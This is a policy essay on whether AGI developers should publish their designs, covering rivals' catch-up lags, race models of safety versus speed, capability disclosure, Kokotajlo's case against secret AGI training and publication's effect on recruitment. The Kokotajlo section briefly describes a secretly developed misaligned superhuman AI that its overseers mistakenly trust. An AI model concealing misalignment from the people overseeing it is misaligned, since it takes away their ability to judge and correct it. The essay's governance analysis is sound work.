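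Rivals that quickly matched last winter's models may take longer to match this spring's. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the newsletter writer scaling01 distinguishes between how long ago the leader was as capable as the follower is now and how long the follower will take to match the leader's current capability. Almost every published figure measures the first. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict when open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made unusually large jumps that April. CAISI, its American counterpart, still judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

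Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) noted that Moonshot's Kimi K3 rivalled leading American models on key benchmarks only ten weeks after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber skills. However, the benchmarks did not test those skills. When UK AISI and CAISI tested them, Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest closed models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation, or training on another model's answers, as a possible reason. A model trained this way will be weakest where it had few answers to learn from.

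The cost of catching up has also fallen fast. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, looked at models that reached a given test score with less computing power than any earlier model. From 2023 to 2025, the computing power needed for the same score fell by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how the scores are combined. At the 16-fold rate, a capability that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $6 million a year from now. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects other researchers' estimates of only 3- or 4-fold a year. At the 3-fold rate, the same capability would still cost about $33 million.

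The higher figure includes improvements made after the first stage of training, which older estimates mostly left out. It is also shaky, because the yearly factor ranged from 2 to about 30,000 across individual score levels. One critic of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* blamed the high figure on two wastefully trained models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, but withdrew the objection after the paper's author removed them and got 16 and 44. The critic still considered the method unreliable, partly because newer models may be tuned to the tests, but the critic's forecast for the next year implied a thirteenfold fall. MIRI forecast a factor of about 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

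### A slow match is not always a slow leak

These figures measure how fast performance spreads, not ideas, and a developer can have an idea long before it has the performance. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI. Even if both had learned Anthropic's best methods on the day it first used them, they would still have had to wait for chips. Epoch AI also points out that a new training run might take three months, which would leave one month of a four-month lag for learning the idea and testing it.

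Other developers can also gain some of a leader's performance without learning the withheld idea, as they do through distillation. Better training data could likewise let them match the leader's scores. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from improved data.

Benchmarks and release dates also introduce errors into estimates of the lag. Developers can tune their models to well-known benchmarks, and *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. DeepMind finished Gopher seven months after the GPT-3 paper but didn't describe it publicly for another year, so an outsider would have measured a lag of nineteen months. Today's closed developers sometimes keep their best models for internal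 use, which makes the gap look smaller than it is.

The part of the lag that matters when deciding whether to publish is the time rivals spend without the idea. Of the estimates here, only Cottier's six months for GPT-3 is an attempt to isolate that time, and he based it on judgement.

### The months that publishing gives away

Suppose a rival would need six months to match the thirty researchers' method if the researchers kept it secret, and two months if they published it. The rival needs two months to build and test the method either way. It would spend the other four coming up with the idea, so publishing saves it four months.

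| Time to match a secret method | Time to match a published one | Months that publishing gives the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 2 months | 22 |
| 12 months | 2 months | 10 |
| 6 months | 2 months | 4 |
| 3 months | 2 months | 1 |
| 2 months | 2 months | 0 |

Secrecy achieves almost nothing in the last two rows, where the rival is about to find the method or has effectively found it already. DeepSeek and Moonshot were in that position with their long-text methods. A secret as unexpected as IBM's cipher attack would belong above the top row. Cottier's interval for GPT-3, one to eighteen months, covers most of the table, even though he was looking back at a well-documented case. The thirty researchers would have to guess in advance, and they would probably overestimate their lead because they can't see their rivals' unpublished work.

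Leaks lower the first number. In the second row, a secret would last twelve months. If there is a 10% chance each month that somebody leaks the whole method to the rival, secrecy preserves a little over six months on average instead of ten. If the monthly chance is 30%, it preserves about three. A project with careless security can therefore lose most of the benefit of secrecy while still missing out on all the criticism and help that publishing would have brought.

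Publication also helps some rivals more than others. As in Bostrom's model, it may matter most to a middling group, such as a start-up that would never have had the idea but can raise the money to use it once it is published. An estimate that counts only the months saved by the nearest rival omits these newcomers.

Once the nearest rival has the method, keeping it secret no longer holds that rival back. If the researchers expect this to happen in six months, they could wait that long and then publish without helping that rival. Publishing would still give the method to slower rivals, so waiting makes most sense when very few groups have enough chips to use it.

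### When AI helps with the search

All these lags come from a period when people did most of the research. That has started to change. OpenAI reports "meaningful design contributions coming from AI" in its most recent models, although it attributes most of its faster progress in 2026 to long-term research and investment in computing power. It thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, could conceivably come in quick succession as soon as 2027, because its models moved quite suddenly from failing on open problems in mathematics to solving one after another.

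If AI systems can find new methods, they can presumably also find methods that another company is hiding. OpenAI's essay notes that deep learning has a long history of simple insights that everyone missed for years. Such insights would otherwise stay secret the longest, but AI systems that can search through plausible ideas without tiring might find them quickly. Hints would also be more useful than they are now, because a company that heard somebody had cut training costs to a tenth could assign thousands of AI agents to work out how.

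They would need chips to test their guesses, however. Deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does, as OpenAI acknowledges, so the search would favour companies with large data centres. Epoch AI expects that the leading companies could widen their lead by using their better models to speed up their research. Keeping the strongest models private would strengthen this effect. Three or four leading companies might then rediscover withheld ideas faster while everyone else falls further behind.

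A shorter lag could still leave rivals as far behind as before. If AI halved both numbers in the example, a secret would last three months and a published method would take one month to reproduce, so publishing would shorten the lead by two months instead of four. But if research as a whole had also become twice as fast, developers would make as much progress in those two months as they now make in four.

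## Does sharing designs make the race between developers more dangerous?

A developer that publishes an AGI design gives up some of its lead. Bostrom considers this the most important drawback of openness, because the leader may need the time. In his example, a team has a fully functional AI but needs another six months to make it controllable. The team may not be able to do this work earlier, since a control method can depend on details of the finished system. If its lead is eight months, it can stop and do the work, but if its lead is only two months, stopping would mean letting somebody else, perhaps less careful, finish first.

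A lead also lets a developer accept worse performance for the sake of safety. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer far ahead could use the slow version while it looked for a better method or negotiated limits with other countries, but a developer with close rivals would soon fall behind if it did the same.

The harm from publishing therefore depends on how long the safety work takes. In the earlier example, the thirty researchers would have a six-month lead if they kept their method secret and a two-month lead if they published it. If making the system safe takes four months, they have enough time only if they keep the method secret. If it takes two weeks, they have time either way, and if it takes three years, neither lead is long enough. Nobody knows which of these is closest to the truth.

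### Who ends up with the power

Bostrom also sees a benefit in a closer race, because one small group is less likely to keep the gains from AGI for itself. When algorithms are shared, the main advantage one developer can have over another is computing power, which many countries have some of and can partly control. A single laboratory could more easily stumble on a decisive idea than buy most of the world's chips.

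This advantage could disappear if chips were plentiful and AGI needed only one more insight. A small group could then combine that insight with everything others had published and build AGI first. While chips remain scarce, publishing a design would mostly spread power among large companies and governments, which falls far short of giving everyone AGI.

Having several powerful AIs might not keep people safe either. Bostrom points out that competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species alive at the time. If developers all build from the same published design, their AIs may also share the same flaw. Bostrom also worries about a world in which nobody can enforce an agreement. If engineering a destructive microbe becomes cheap and defending against it very expensive, each additional independent power makes the release of one more likely. Fewer powers at the start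 might coordinate more easily.

Bostrom concludes that the political effects of openness probably increase the risk of human extinction on balance. This conclusion assumes that a few powerful actors would use their position to prevent disasters, which Hibbard would dispute. Bostrom also notes that people who mainly want a share of the benefits in their own lifetime have more reason to welcome a close race.

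### A model with two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) expresses the worry about racing as a small mathematical model. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that harms everyone.

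Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds. If *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Dropping every precaution raises a team's score by 1, so a lead of 0.4 over another team is 40% of what a team could gain by abandoning safety altogether. If skipping all safety work would save ten months, that lead is four months.

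Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *D*. The follower then compares two outcomes:

- If it overtakes, its own AI works with a probability just under *s* − *D*, so overtaking is worth about *s* − *D*.
- If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the follower.

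The follower does better by overtaking when *s* − *D* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader can therefore take precautions up to *D*/*e* without giving the follower a reason to overtake. It has no reason to take fewer, because it is already winning, and it would lose if it took more. This is a Nash equilibrium, where neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. When *D* is smaller than *e*, the chance of a disaster is 1 − *D*/*e*, and when *D* is at least as large as *e*, the leader can be completely safe and still win. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

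Now suppose the leader publishes its design, and this cuts the gap from 0.4 to 0.1.

| Enmity | Chance of disaster with a gap of 0.4 | Chance of disaster with a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 60% |

Publication adds 30 percentage points to the risk between bitter rivals and 60 points when enmity is 0.5. The friendlier rivals had more safety to lose because the gap of 0.4 before publication already allowed them to be fairly safe. If the gap had fallen from 0.9 to 0.6 with enmity at 0.5, the risk would not have changed, because the gap would still have been large enough for the leader to be completely safe.

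The table holds enmity fixed, but sharing could also reduce it. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between groups, partly by sharing technologies or discoveries, and Bostrom thinks developers would have less reason to hurry if they expected to share in the benefits whoever won. Because the result depends on *D*/*e*, sharing a design leaves the risk unchanged if enmity falls in the same proportion as the gap, which in the example means from 1 to 0.25. A paper posted online is unlikely to reduce enmity that much, since a rival can use the method without becoming friendlier. A joint project that had agreed how to divide the benefits might come closer.

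A published design can also bring new teams into the race. With enmity and maximum capability both at 1, and everyone's capability known, the average risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. More teams make it more likely that somebody is close behind the leader. These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured enmity or how much safety precautions slow a team on these scales.

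### What rivals know about each other

Publishing a design gives rivals the method and usually also shows them how far the developer has got. A developer can do one without the other. It can publish its test scores, which reveals its standing but not its method, or share the method privately with one ally, which closes the gap between them without revealing its standing to anyone else.

In the model, revealing capabilities can lower or raise the risk of disaster, depending on how far ahead the leader is. A team that knows only its own capability has to guess how careful it can be and still win. If there are two teams and enmity is 1, it chooses a safety level equal to half its capability, so a leader with capability 0.9 chooses 0.45 and has a 55% chance of causing a disaster. If both teams reveal their capabilities, the leader instead chooses a safety level equal to the gap between them.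 The risk falls to 30% if the rival is at 0.2, a gap of 0.7, but rises to 90% if the rival is at 0.8, a gap of 0.1.

To see which effect is larger on average, we can put some numbers into the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive for two teams.

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
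| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases the danger, and total ignorance is safest in every row. But developers test their own systems constantly, so in practice they choose between the last two columns. Of those two, revealing capabilities is the more dangerous option in the first two rows and the less dangerous one in the last two, where enmity is moderate and capability varies less. Armstrong and colleagues mention this exception, but not in their summary.

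If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. If teams also know each other's capability, any close race is dangerous, even between two strong teams. When capability varies widely, close races are more common than races between two very weak teams, so revealing each team's capability does more harm than keeping it private.

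### When the better team can lose

In this model the team with the higher score always wins, but real research involves more luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the trade-off between safety and speed but give the weaker team some chance of winning. Their decisiveness parameter, *m*, measures how reliably a higher score leads to victory. A team that scores 0.2 higher than its rival wins about 55% of the time when *m* is 1 and about 88% when *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the race approaches the one Armstrong's group studied.

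When luck affects who wins, developers are less tempted to cut corners, because doing so no longer guarantees a win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that revealing capabilities is then safer than keeping them private, unless the race is very decisive. With enmity at 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, revealing capabilities becomes more dangerous once *m*, which measures decisiveness, passes 6. Even then, it may add little risk. At the same settings, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*, which assume that the developer with the better score always wins, give a risk of about 49% whether capabilities are public or private.

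They expect races to become more decisive near the end. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody knew how much extra effort would help. By 1942 American planners could forecast fairly accurately when a bomb would be ready, and they became more willing to spend heavily and take risks. This suggests developers should be open about their standing early in a race and more careful about this later. It is hard to say where AI is now. Steady gains from computing power make the race look decisive, but occasional large jumps from new ideas make it look less so.

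Both false and accurate information about a rival can speed up a race, as two American races with the Soviet Union show. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American officials believed they were far behind and built missiles quickly, but in 1961 they learned that the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. An honest disclosure might have prevented this build-up. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 accurately showed that the Soviet Union was a close competitor, and the United States responded by speeding up its own satellite programme. South Africa avoided provoking such a response by keeping its nuclear weapons secret.

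Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so they are not independent tests of it. The missile race was also a race to build more of a known weapon rather than to invent one. But the comparison shows why a developer's announcement needs to be credible. A rival may still speed up to be safe if it suspects the developer is exaggerating or hiding an advantage.

A wide gap isn't always reassuring either. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, study when a country uses a risky technology before learning to make it safe. As Emery-Xu's group summarises their results, a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high, because a hostile country that is far behind may be willing to gamble on using the technology before it is safe. In Armstrong's model the follower can't do this, since the leader always finishes first.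 Sharing enough to keep a desperate enemy from gambling could conceivably reduce the danger, but the leader would be helping a country it distrusts.

### More than one dangerous system

Armstrong's model includes only the winner's safety, but losing teams can also switch on a dangerous AI, since they run tests too and may keep building after someone else has won. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the winner accounts for between half and all of the overall safety, and the loser accounts for the rest. The risk rises as the loser's share grows, because each team bears the full burden of its own precautions but controls only part of the result, so it takes fewer of them. When neither team knows its own or its rival's capability and enmity is 1, giving the two teams equal responsibility halves the safety they choose, unless they would have chosen complete safety anyway.

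This matters for publishing because a design can reach groups that have no chance of finishing first. A slow start-up working from a published design adds little risk if only the first AGI is dangerous, but it adds some if every AGI is dangerous, however late it finishes. Alexander's argument for secrecy depended on the first system being so powerful that nobody could correct it. A slower takeoff makes that first system less decisive, but gives other developers more time to build their own systems and make their own mistakes.

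Competition also affects people in ways that a model of perfectly calculating teams may not capture. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Their position in the race and their rivals' actions both affected their choices. They took fewer risks when they could lose a great deal themselves, but many still chose unsafe development. This supports the general worry about racing, although participants in an experiment have much less to lose than a company or a government.

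### Publishing a safety method as well

Both models assume that working on safety slows a team down. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on Armstrong's model, justifies this by supposing that the technical standards needed for safety are expensive to implement. Neither model lets a team publish a cheaper way to meet those standards, but that option would be easy to add.

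Suppose that complete safety costs a team *k* units of capability instead of 1. A team's score is now *c* − *ks*, and repeating the earlier derivation shows that the leader chooses safety *D*/(*ke*), up to the maximum of 1. With enmity at 1, publishing the thirty researchers' design has the following effects:

| What the researchers publish | Gap | Cost of complete safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
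| Nothing | 0.4 | 1 | 60% |
| The design | 0.1 | 1 | 90% |
| The design and a method that makes safety four times cheaper | 0.1 | 0.25 | 60% |
| Only the safety method | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0% |

If a developer publishes a safety method along with a design, the method has to reduce the delay caused by safety work by as much as the design reduces the leader's lead, just to return the risk to its original level. Publishing only the method is much better, which fits Bostrom's approval of openness about safety techniques. This also suggests that developers should judge a safety paper partly by how little its method would slow down a rival in a hurry.

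With enmity at 1, the leader could get the same benefit by keeping the safety method to itself, because in this model the leader always wins and the follower's precautions never matter. That assumption is clearly unrealistic. If the follower might get lucky, or if both teams will eventually build AGI, it matters a great deal whether the follower also has the method.

Safety methods can also change how developers behave over several years. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety knowledge advances steadily. Disaster becomes possible only when the most capable AI exceeds what people know how to make safe. Each firm cares only about its own profits, but a disaster would end them, so both may prefer to advance only as fast as safety knowledge does.

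Whether they do depends on three things: the hazard, meaning the rate at which disasters strike once AI is ahead of safety; the speed of safety progress *g*, as a fraction of the firms' top speed; and how much each firm's capability affects profits. In the simplest version, where the hazard is constant, suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits twice as strongly as its rival's progress lowers them, with strengths of 2 and 1. Pacing is then possible if the hazard is at least 1 − *g*, and racing stops being an equilibrium if the hazard is above 2(1 − *g*). With a hazard of 0.4:

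- If *g* is 0.5, the firms race.
- If *g* is 0.7, they may race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects the other to do.
- If *g* is 0.9, they can still settle on pacing, but racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Publishing safety methods would help if it raised *g*, but it might not be enough. If the hazard starts near zero and grows only gradually as AI gets further ahead of safety, the firms may still race even when safety advances almost as fast as AI.

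The model also gives some reason to doubt that a large lead makes a developer more willing to stop. When the leader slows down, its rival keeps going until it catches up, and both pace themselves only after that. A leader with a large advantage has more profit to lose by allowing this. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, the leader uses its advantage to take more precautions because it only needs to finish first. Real developers probably want both to win and to keep earning money afterwards, so a longer lead could give them more room for safety work but also make them less willing to give up the lead.

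Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms can see exactly where the safety limit is. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even developers trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. A firm that thinks it is keeping to the agreed pace might therefore look to its rival as if it has started to race.

### Kokotajlo's change of mind

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, used to think that openness about AGI development was bad for humanity. He expected it to cause an intense race, and he expected the winner to be someone who cut corners on safety or used AGI aggressively to take power. In 2025 he wrote in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that he had changed his mind.

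Kokotajlo now thinks much of the race is happening anyway. He had expected an announcement of a major advance to make rivals try harder, but concluded that they would be going about as fast as they could whether or not they heard the news. He also expects the Chinese government to find out through spying, and notes that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. Secrecy of this kind mainly keeps information from people who might intervene.

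He has also become more worried about concentrated power. He used to think the best protection was for good people to build AGI first. Now he expects the situation to be so chaotic that even good people would be tempted to abuse their position, for example to avoid trial for reckless decisions they had made.

He predicts that a company will keep its AGI secret for months while using it to speed up its own research. Only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. They would be reluctant to consult many outside experts because any of them might leak the secret. He thinks the most likely result is a misaligned superhuman AI that the people in charge mistakenly trust.

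Kokotajlo proposes that companies reveal what their best internal systems can do, explain publicly why they think those systems are safe, and let outside scientists study them under monitoring. He does not want companies to publish everything, and he wants the weights kept away from terrorists. He estimates that his proposal would bring ten to a thousand times as much brainpower to the safety problem, but gives no calculation for this. He says that he is not confident in the argument and even less confident in the particular policies.

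His argument is therefore mainly about revealing a developer's standing and safety reasoning, and it gives little support to publishing an AGI design. Its weakest premise is that rivals are already racing as fast as they can. Even if they are spending all the money they can raise, a convincing announcement can help them raise more and show them what to spend it on. GPT-3 seems to have had some of this effect on Google and DeepMind. Developers may also be more willing to slow down than he assumed. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slowing frontier development so that safety work could catch up, and Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. However, a company can publicly endorse a slower pace while continuing to race.

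If developers do try to slow down, the argument for revealing what they have built is stronger. Fudenberg and Koh show that an agreement to keep pace with safety is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal progress. A firm that breaks the agreement can race until its rival notices. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed and new capabilities stay hidden for six months, the cheater gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress before anyone can respond. Kokotajlo guesses that companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after they first have it, so the problem could be serious.

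In this model, hidden progress matters only at intermediate levels of risk. If the risk is low enough, the firms race even when they can see each other's progress, and if it is high enough, they can keep to a safe pace even when they can't. An independent evaluator working inside each company could shorten the delay without publishing the design. Armstrong's model does not capture this benefit because its teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond later.

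A race can also cause secrecy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing encourages developers to hide their work, which makes public debate about the risks harder, and that racing makes countries less able to cooperate on safety research. A close race between secretive developers would have the drawbacks of both publishing designs and keeping them secret.

One reader who replied to *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* doubted that American companies could spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union had spied on the Manhattan Project. If they can't, revealing internal results and giving outsiders access to a model could speed up competitors a great deal by pointing them towards the right research, helping them attract investment and letting them train on its answers. Even a policy meant to reveal only how far along a company is could then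 narrow its lead.

A second reader answered that people in the industry and major investors already know roughly what is happening, while the public can dismiss the same claims as hype until somebody credible confirms them. This reader was most unsure whether American companies would spend more on safety if their domestic rivals were further behind. Most arguments for protecting a lead assume that they would, but there is little evidence for this. A company with nobody close behind could use the extra time to work on safety, develop products or extend its lead.

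The effect may also depend on which companies reveal information. One reader suggested that information should ideally flow from the most reckless companies to the more careful ones. Companies that spend heavily on security may also spend more on safety. If so, forcing every company to be open would take more information from the careful ones, since careless companies leak anyway. The same reader estimated a 2% to 20% chance that public pressure would make companies spend less well on safety, because they might concentrate on lawsuits and bad publicity.

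Others doubted that openness would spread power, because whoever decides what goals a superintelligent AI pursues may effectively control the future, however many people are watching. One reader expected that if a company went public with its work and tried to let everyone vote on those goals, the US government would take over the process or the vote would produce something arbitrary and perhaps harmful. Another hoped that a well-meaning laboratory would keep the final stage secret even from the White House, so that it could make the AGI work for humanity before officials could stop it. Kokotajlo's opponents on this point, who don't necessarily trust secret projects, think someone will have that much power with or without openness and disagree about who would use it best.

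## How does disclosure affect funding and recruitment?

A developer that publishes gives up part of its lead but may attract staff and funding. Researchers like to work where they can publish, and funders can judge a project more easily when they can see its results. These benefits help explain why companies with little interest in openness for its own sake used to publish their AI research. Several have since become more secretive, which is some evidence of how much they valued openness.

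### What researchers will give up in order to publish

Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, tried to estimate how much pay scientists give up for the right to publish. He surveyed biologists who were finishing a job search and compared the offers each had received. His main sample was 66 people with 166 research offers. For the same person, offers that allowed publication paid about 25% less on average than offers that didn't. The difference disappeared when Stern ignored who had received which offer, because the best scientists tend to get both high pay and the freedom to publish.

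At that discount, the payroll for thirty researchers who can't publish would pay for forty who can. But the estimate is fragile. More than 90% of the offers allowed publication, so of the 123 offers with usable salary data, probably no more than about a dozen prohibited it. The discount was also smaller, and only marginally significant, when Stern left out academic jobs. And salaries are a smaller part of the budget at an AI company that spends billions on chips, so the discount would save the company proportionally less.

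Researchers differ widely in how much they value publishing. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates. Some would not give up publishing for almost any amount of money, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up without extra pay. Candidates who rated their own ability highly, or who trained at top institutions, wanted more money to give it up.

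A secretive company can avoid paying extra by hiring researchers who don't care about publishing. But in *The Price of Silence*, a study of 1,400 life scientists, Sauermann and Roach warn that such a company may have less able staff. They add that a researcher who accepts lower pay in order to publish may be building a reputation to sell later. That researcher may soon ask for a raise or leave, so an employer that attracts people by letting them publish may find them harder to keep.

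### Why a company might publish

Bostrom gives several reasons why a company might do open research even if it cared only about profit. Its staff become better at understanding and using other people's discoveries. Copying an idea takes time, so the company can profit from it for a while after publishing. The company may also own something that the idea makes more valuable. In Bostrom's example, a mining company invents a way to extract its previously unreachable ore and profits even if other mining companies copy the technique. An AI company's chips and customers play the same role as the ore. Google can profit from a widely known training method if it has more computing power than its rivals to use it with.

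Bostrom's last reason is recruitment. Researchers publish partly to show their skill to peers and future employers, and he thinks this motive is strongest among the most capable young researchers, who have the most to gain. *Bread Upon the Waters* (2025), a paper on corporate science, describes publication as the result of a negotiation between scientists who want to publish and firms that want to keep the findings private. It suggests that firms benefit when outside scientists build on the published work.

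### OpenAI's recruiting strategy

Recruitment was central to OpenAI's launch. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and OpenAI's own posts. Three days before the launch in December 2015, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. A few weeks later, someone sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open?* and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded it to his co-founders, and Sutskever replied on 2 January 2016.

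Sutskever accepted Alexander's argument about a hard takeoff, and Musk agreed with him. Sutskever wrote that it would make sense for OpenAI to be less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI after it was built, not that OpenAI had to share the science. But he called sharing everything "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes".

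OpenAI (2024) quoted Sutskever's email to show that Musk had known the company might not open-source AGI, but left out the clause about recruitment. *After Elon Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI*, a commentary in TheWrap, concluded from the full sentence that openness had been mostly a recruiting tactic. But Sutskever named recruitment as a reason to share without saying it was the main one. In March 2016, his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in a draft answer to a *Wired* fact-checker that giving away research seemed best for the world in the short term but might not be later.

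The emails also show that OpenAI first offered its founding staff $175,000 a year, then added $100,000 the day after the launch, when it expected DeepMind to make large counteroffers. Brockman noted that Facebook's AI laboratory had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million. Because Facebook's laboratory also published freely, whoever turned that offer down must have wanted something other than openness, such as OpenAI's mission or the chance to start something new with people they admired.

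Apple is a better comparison because it didn't let its AI researchers publish. In February 2016 Brockman called Apple "a bit desperate". It was offering $550,000 in cash, and he didn't think anyone good was accepting. He may have been too dismissive because he was competing with Apple for the same people, but Apple soon changed its policy.

### Apple opens up, and others close

In November 2016 Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, said that Apple's secrecy could make it harder for the company to hire the best people, according to *Apple is finally going to start publishing its AI research* in Business Insider. A month later Apple's director of AI research, Russ Salakhutdinov, announced that its researchers could publish. SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016) reports that he said the goal was to attract and retain talent. Apple's first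 paper appeared before the end of the year. Fortune (2016) noted that the old ban had hurt Apple's recruiting. Nobody seems to have published figures on how much the change helped.

Other companies became more secretive after ChatGPT's release, a change Albergotti (2024) describes in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*. For about a decade, they had attracted academics with high pay and the promise that they could keep publishing. By early 2024, leading companies were asking staff to keep their achievements secret. When Albergotti asked the head of one large AI company whether it planned to publish its discoveries, the executive looked at him as if he were crazy.

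Google restricted the publication of its AI research in early 2023, partly because it worried that its papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT. *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, by Fox Business, cites a *Washington Post* report that researchers could publish only after Google had a chance to use their findings in its products. Around the same time, Sutskever told The Verge that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so widely.

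In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had gone further in restricting publication. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), seven current and former scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, with some strategically important papers on generative AI held for six months. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that DeepMind held back work showing weaknesses in Google's models and in OpenAI's. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing. The six-month delay protects a lead, but withholding evidence of weaknesses could make it harder for outsiders to find out what is unsafe.

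Meta had been the most open of the large American developers. In October 2025, The Information reported that Meta had begun to require extra review before FAIR, its long-standing research laboratory, could publish. It also reported that LeCun was unhappy enough to have talked about resigning. The next month, he announced that he was leaving to start a company.

### Did researchers leave because of the rules?

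Staffing figures for DeepMind suggest, but do not prove, that secrecy drives researchers away. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports an analysis by the data company Zeki, which tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. DeepMind hired about twelve of them for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only two by the third quarter of 2026. Its share of all such hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from nearly half in 2022–23 to less than a fifth in 2025–26. Zeki's founder said the decline coincided with DeepMind's tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions.

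But where people went counts against this explanation. Over the previous year, 25% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Albergotti reports that Anthropic said it was committed to publishing all its safety research but held back capabilities findings for competitive reasons, and that OpenAI released very little about its most advanced work. Someone who mainly wanted to publish new training methods would have little reason to choose Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic also had the highest ratio of hires to departures that Nolan reports, 22 to 1 in 2025.

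DeepMind's staff had other reasons to leave. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that employees blamed the departures on aggressive offers from rivals, frustration at falling behind, and the chance to own stock in companies that had not yet gone public. One engineer had been working sixty-hour weeks for a long time. Others objected to Google's military work, and Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several said publicly they had resigned over Google's April 2026 agreement with the Pentagon.

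The publication rules coincided with a broader change in the work. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Many might have left even if DeepMind had let them publish everything, because they would have had less time for the research they wanted to write about.

LeCun may have left Meta for several reasons. He had argued for years that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, while Meta was putting more money into them. Meta had also created a new group to build advanced AI under Alexandr Wang, a much younger executive, and in October 2025 it cut about 600 jobs from its AI organisation, including some at FAIR. The review rule may have added to his frustration, but no one can say whether he would have stayed without it.

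The strongest evidence that openness helps with hiring comes from the years when most leading employers allowed publication and a company such as Apple stood out by forbidding it. Once the leading companies had all become more secretive, researchers who wanted to work on the most capable models could no longer avoid secrecy by changing jobs, so each company had less to lose by tightening its own rules. If several developers agreed to withhold dangerous findings, each would probably lose fewer staff to the others than if it withheld them alone.

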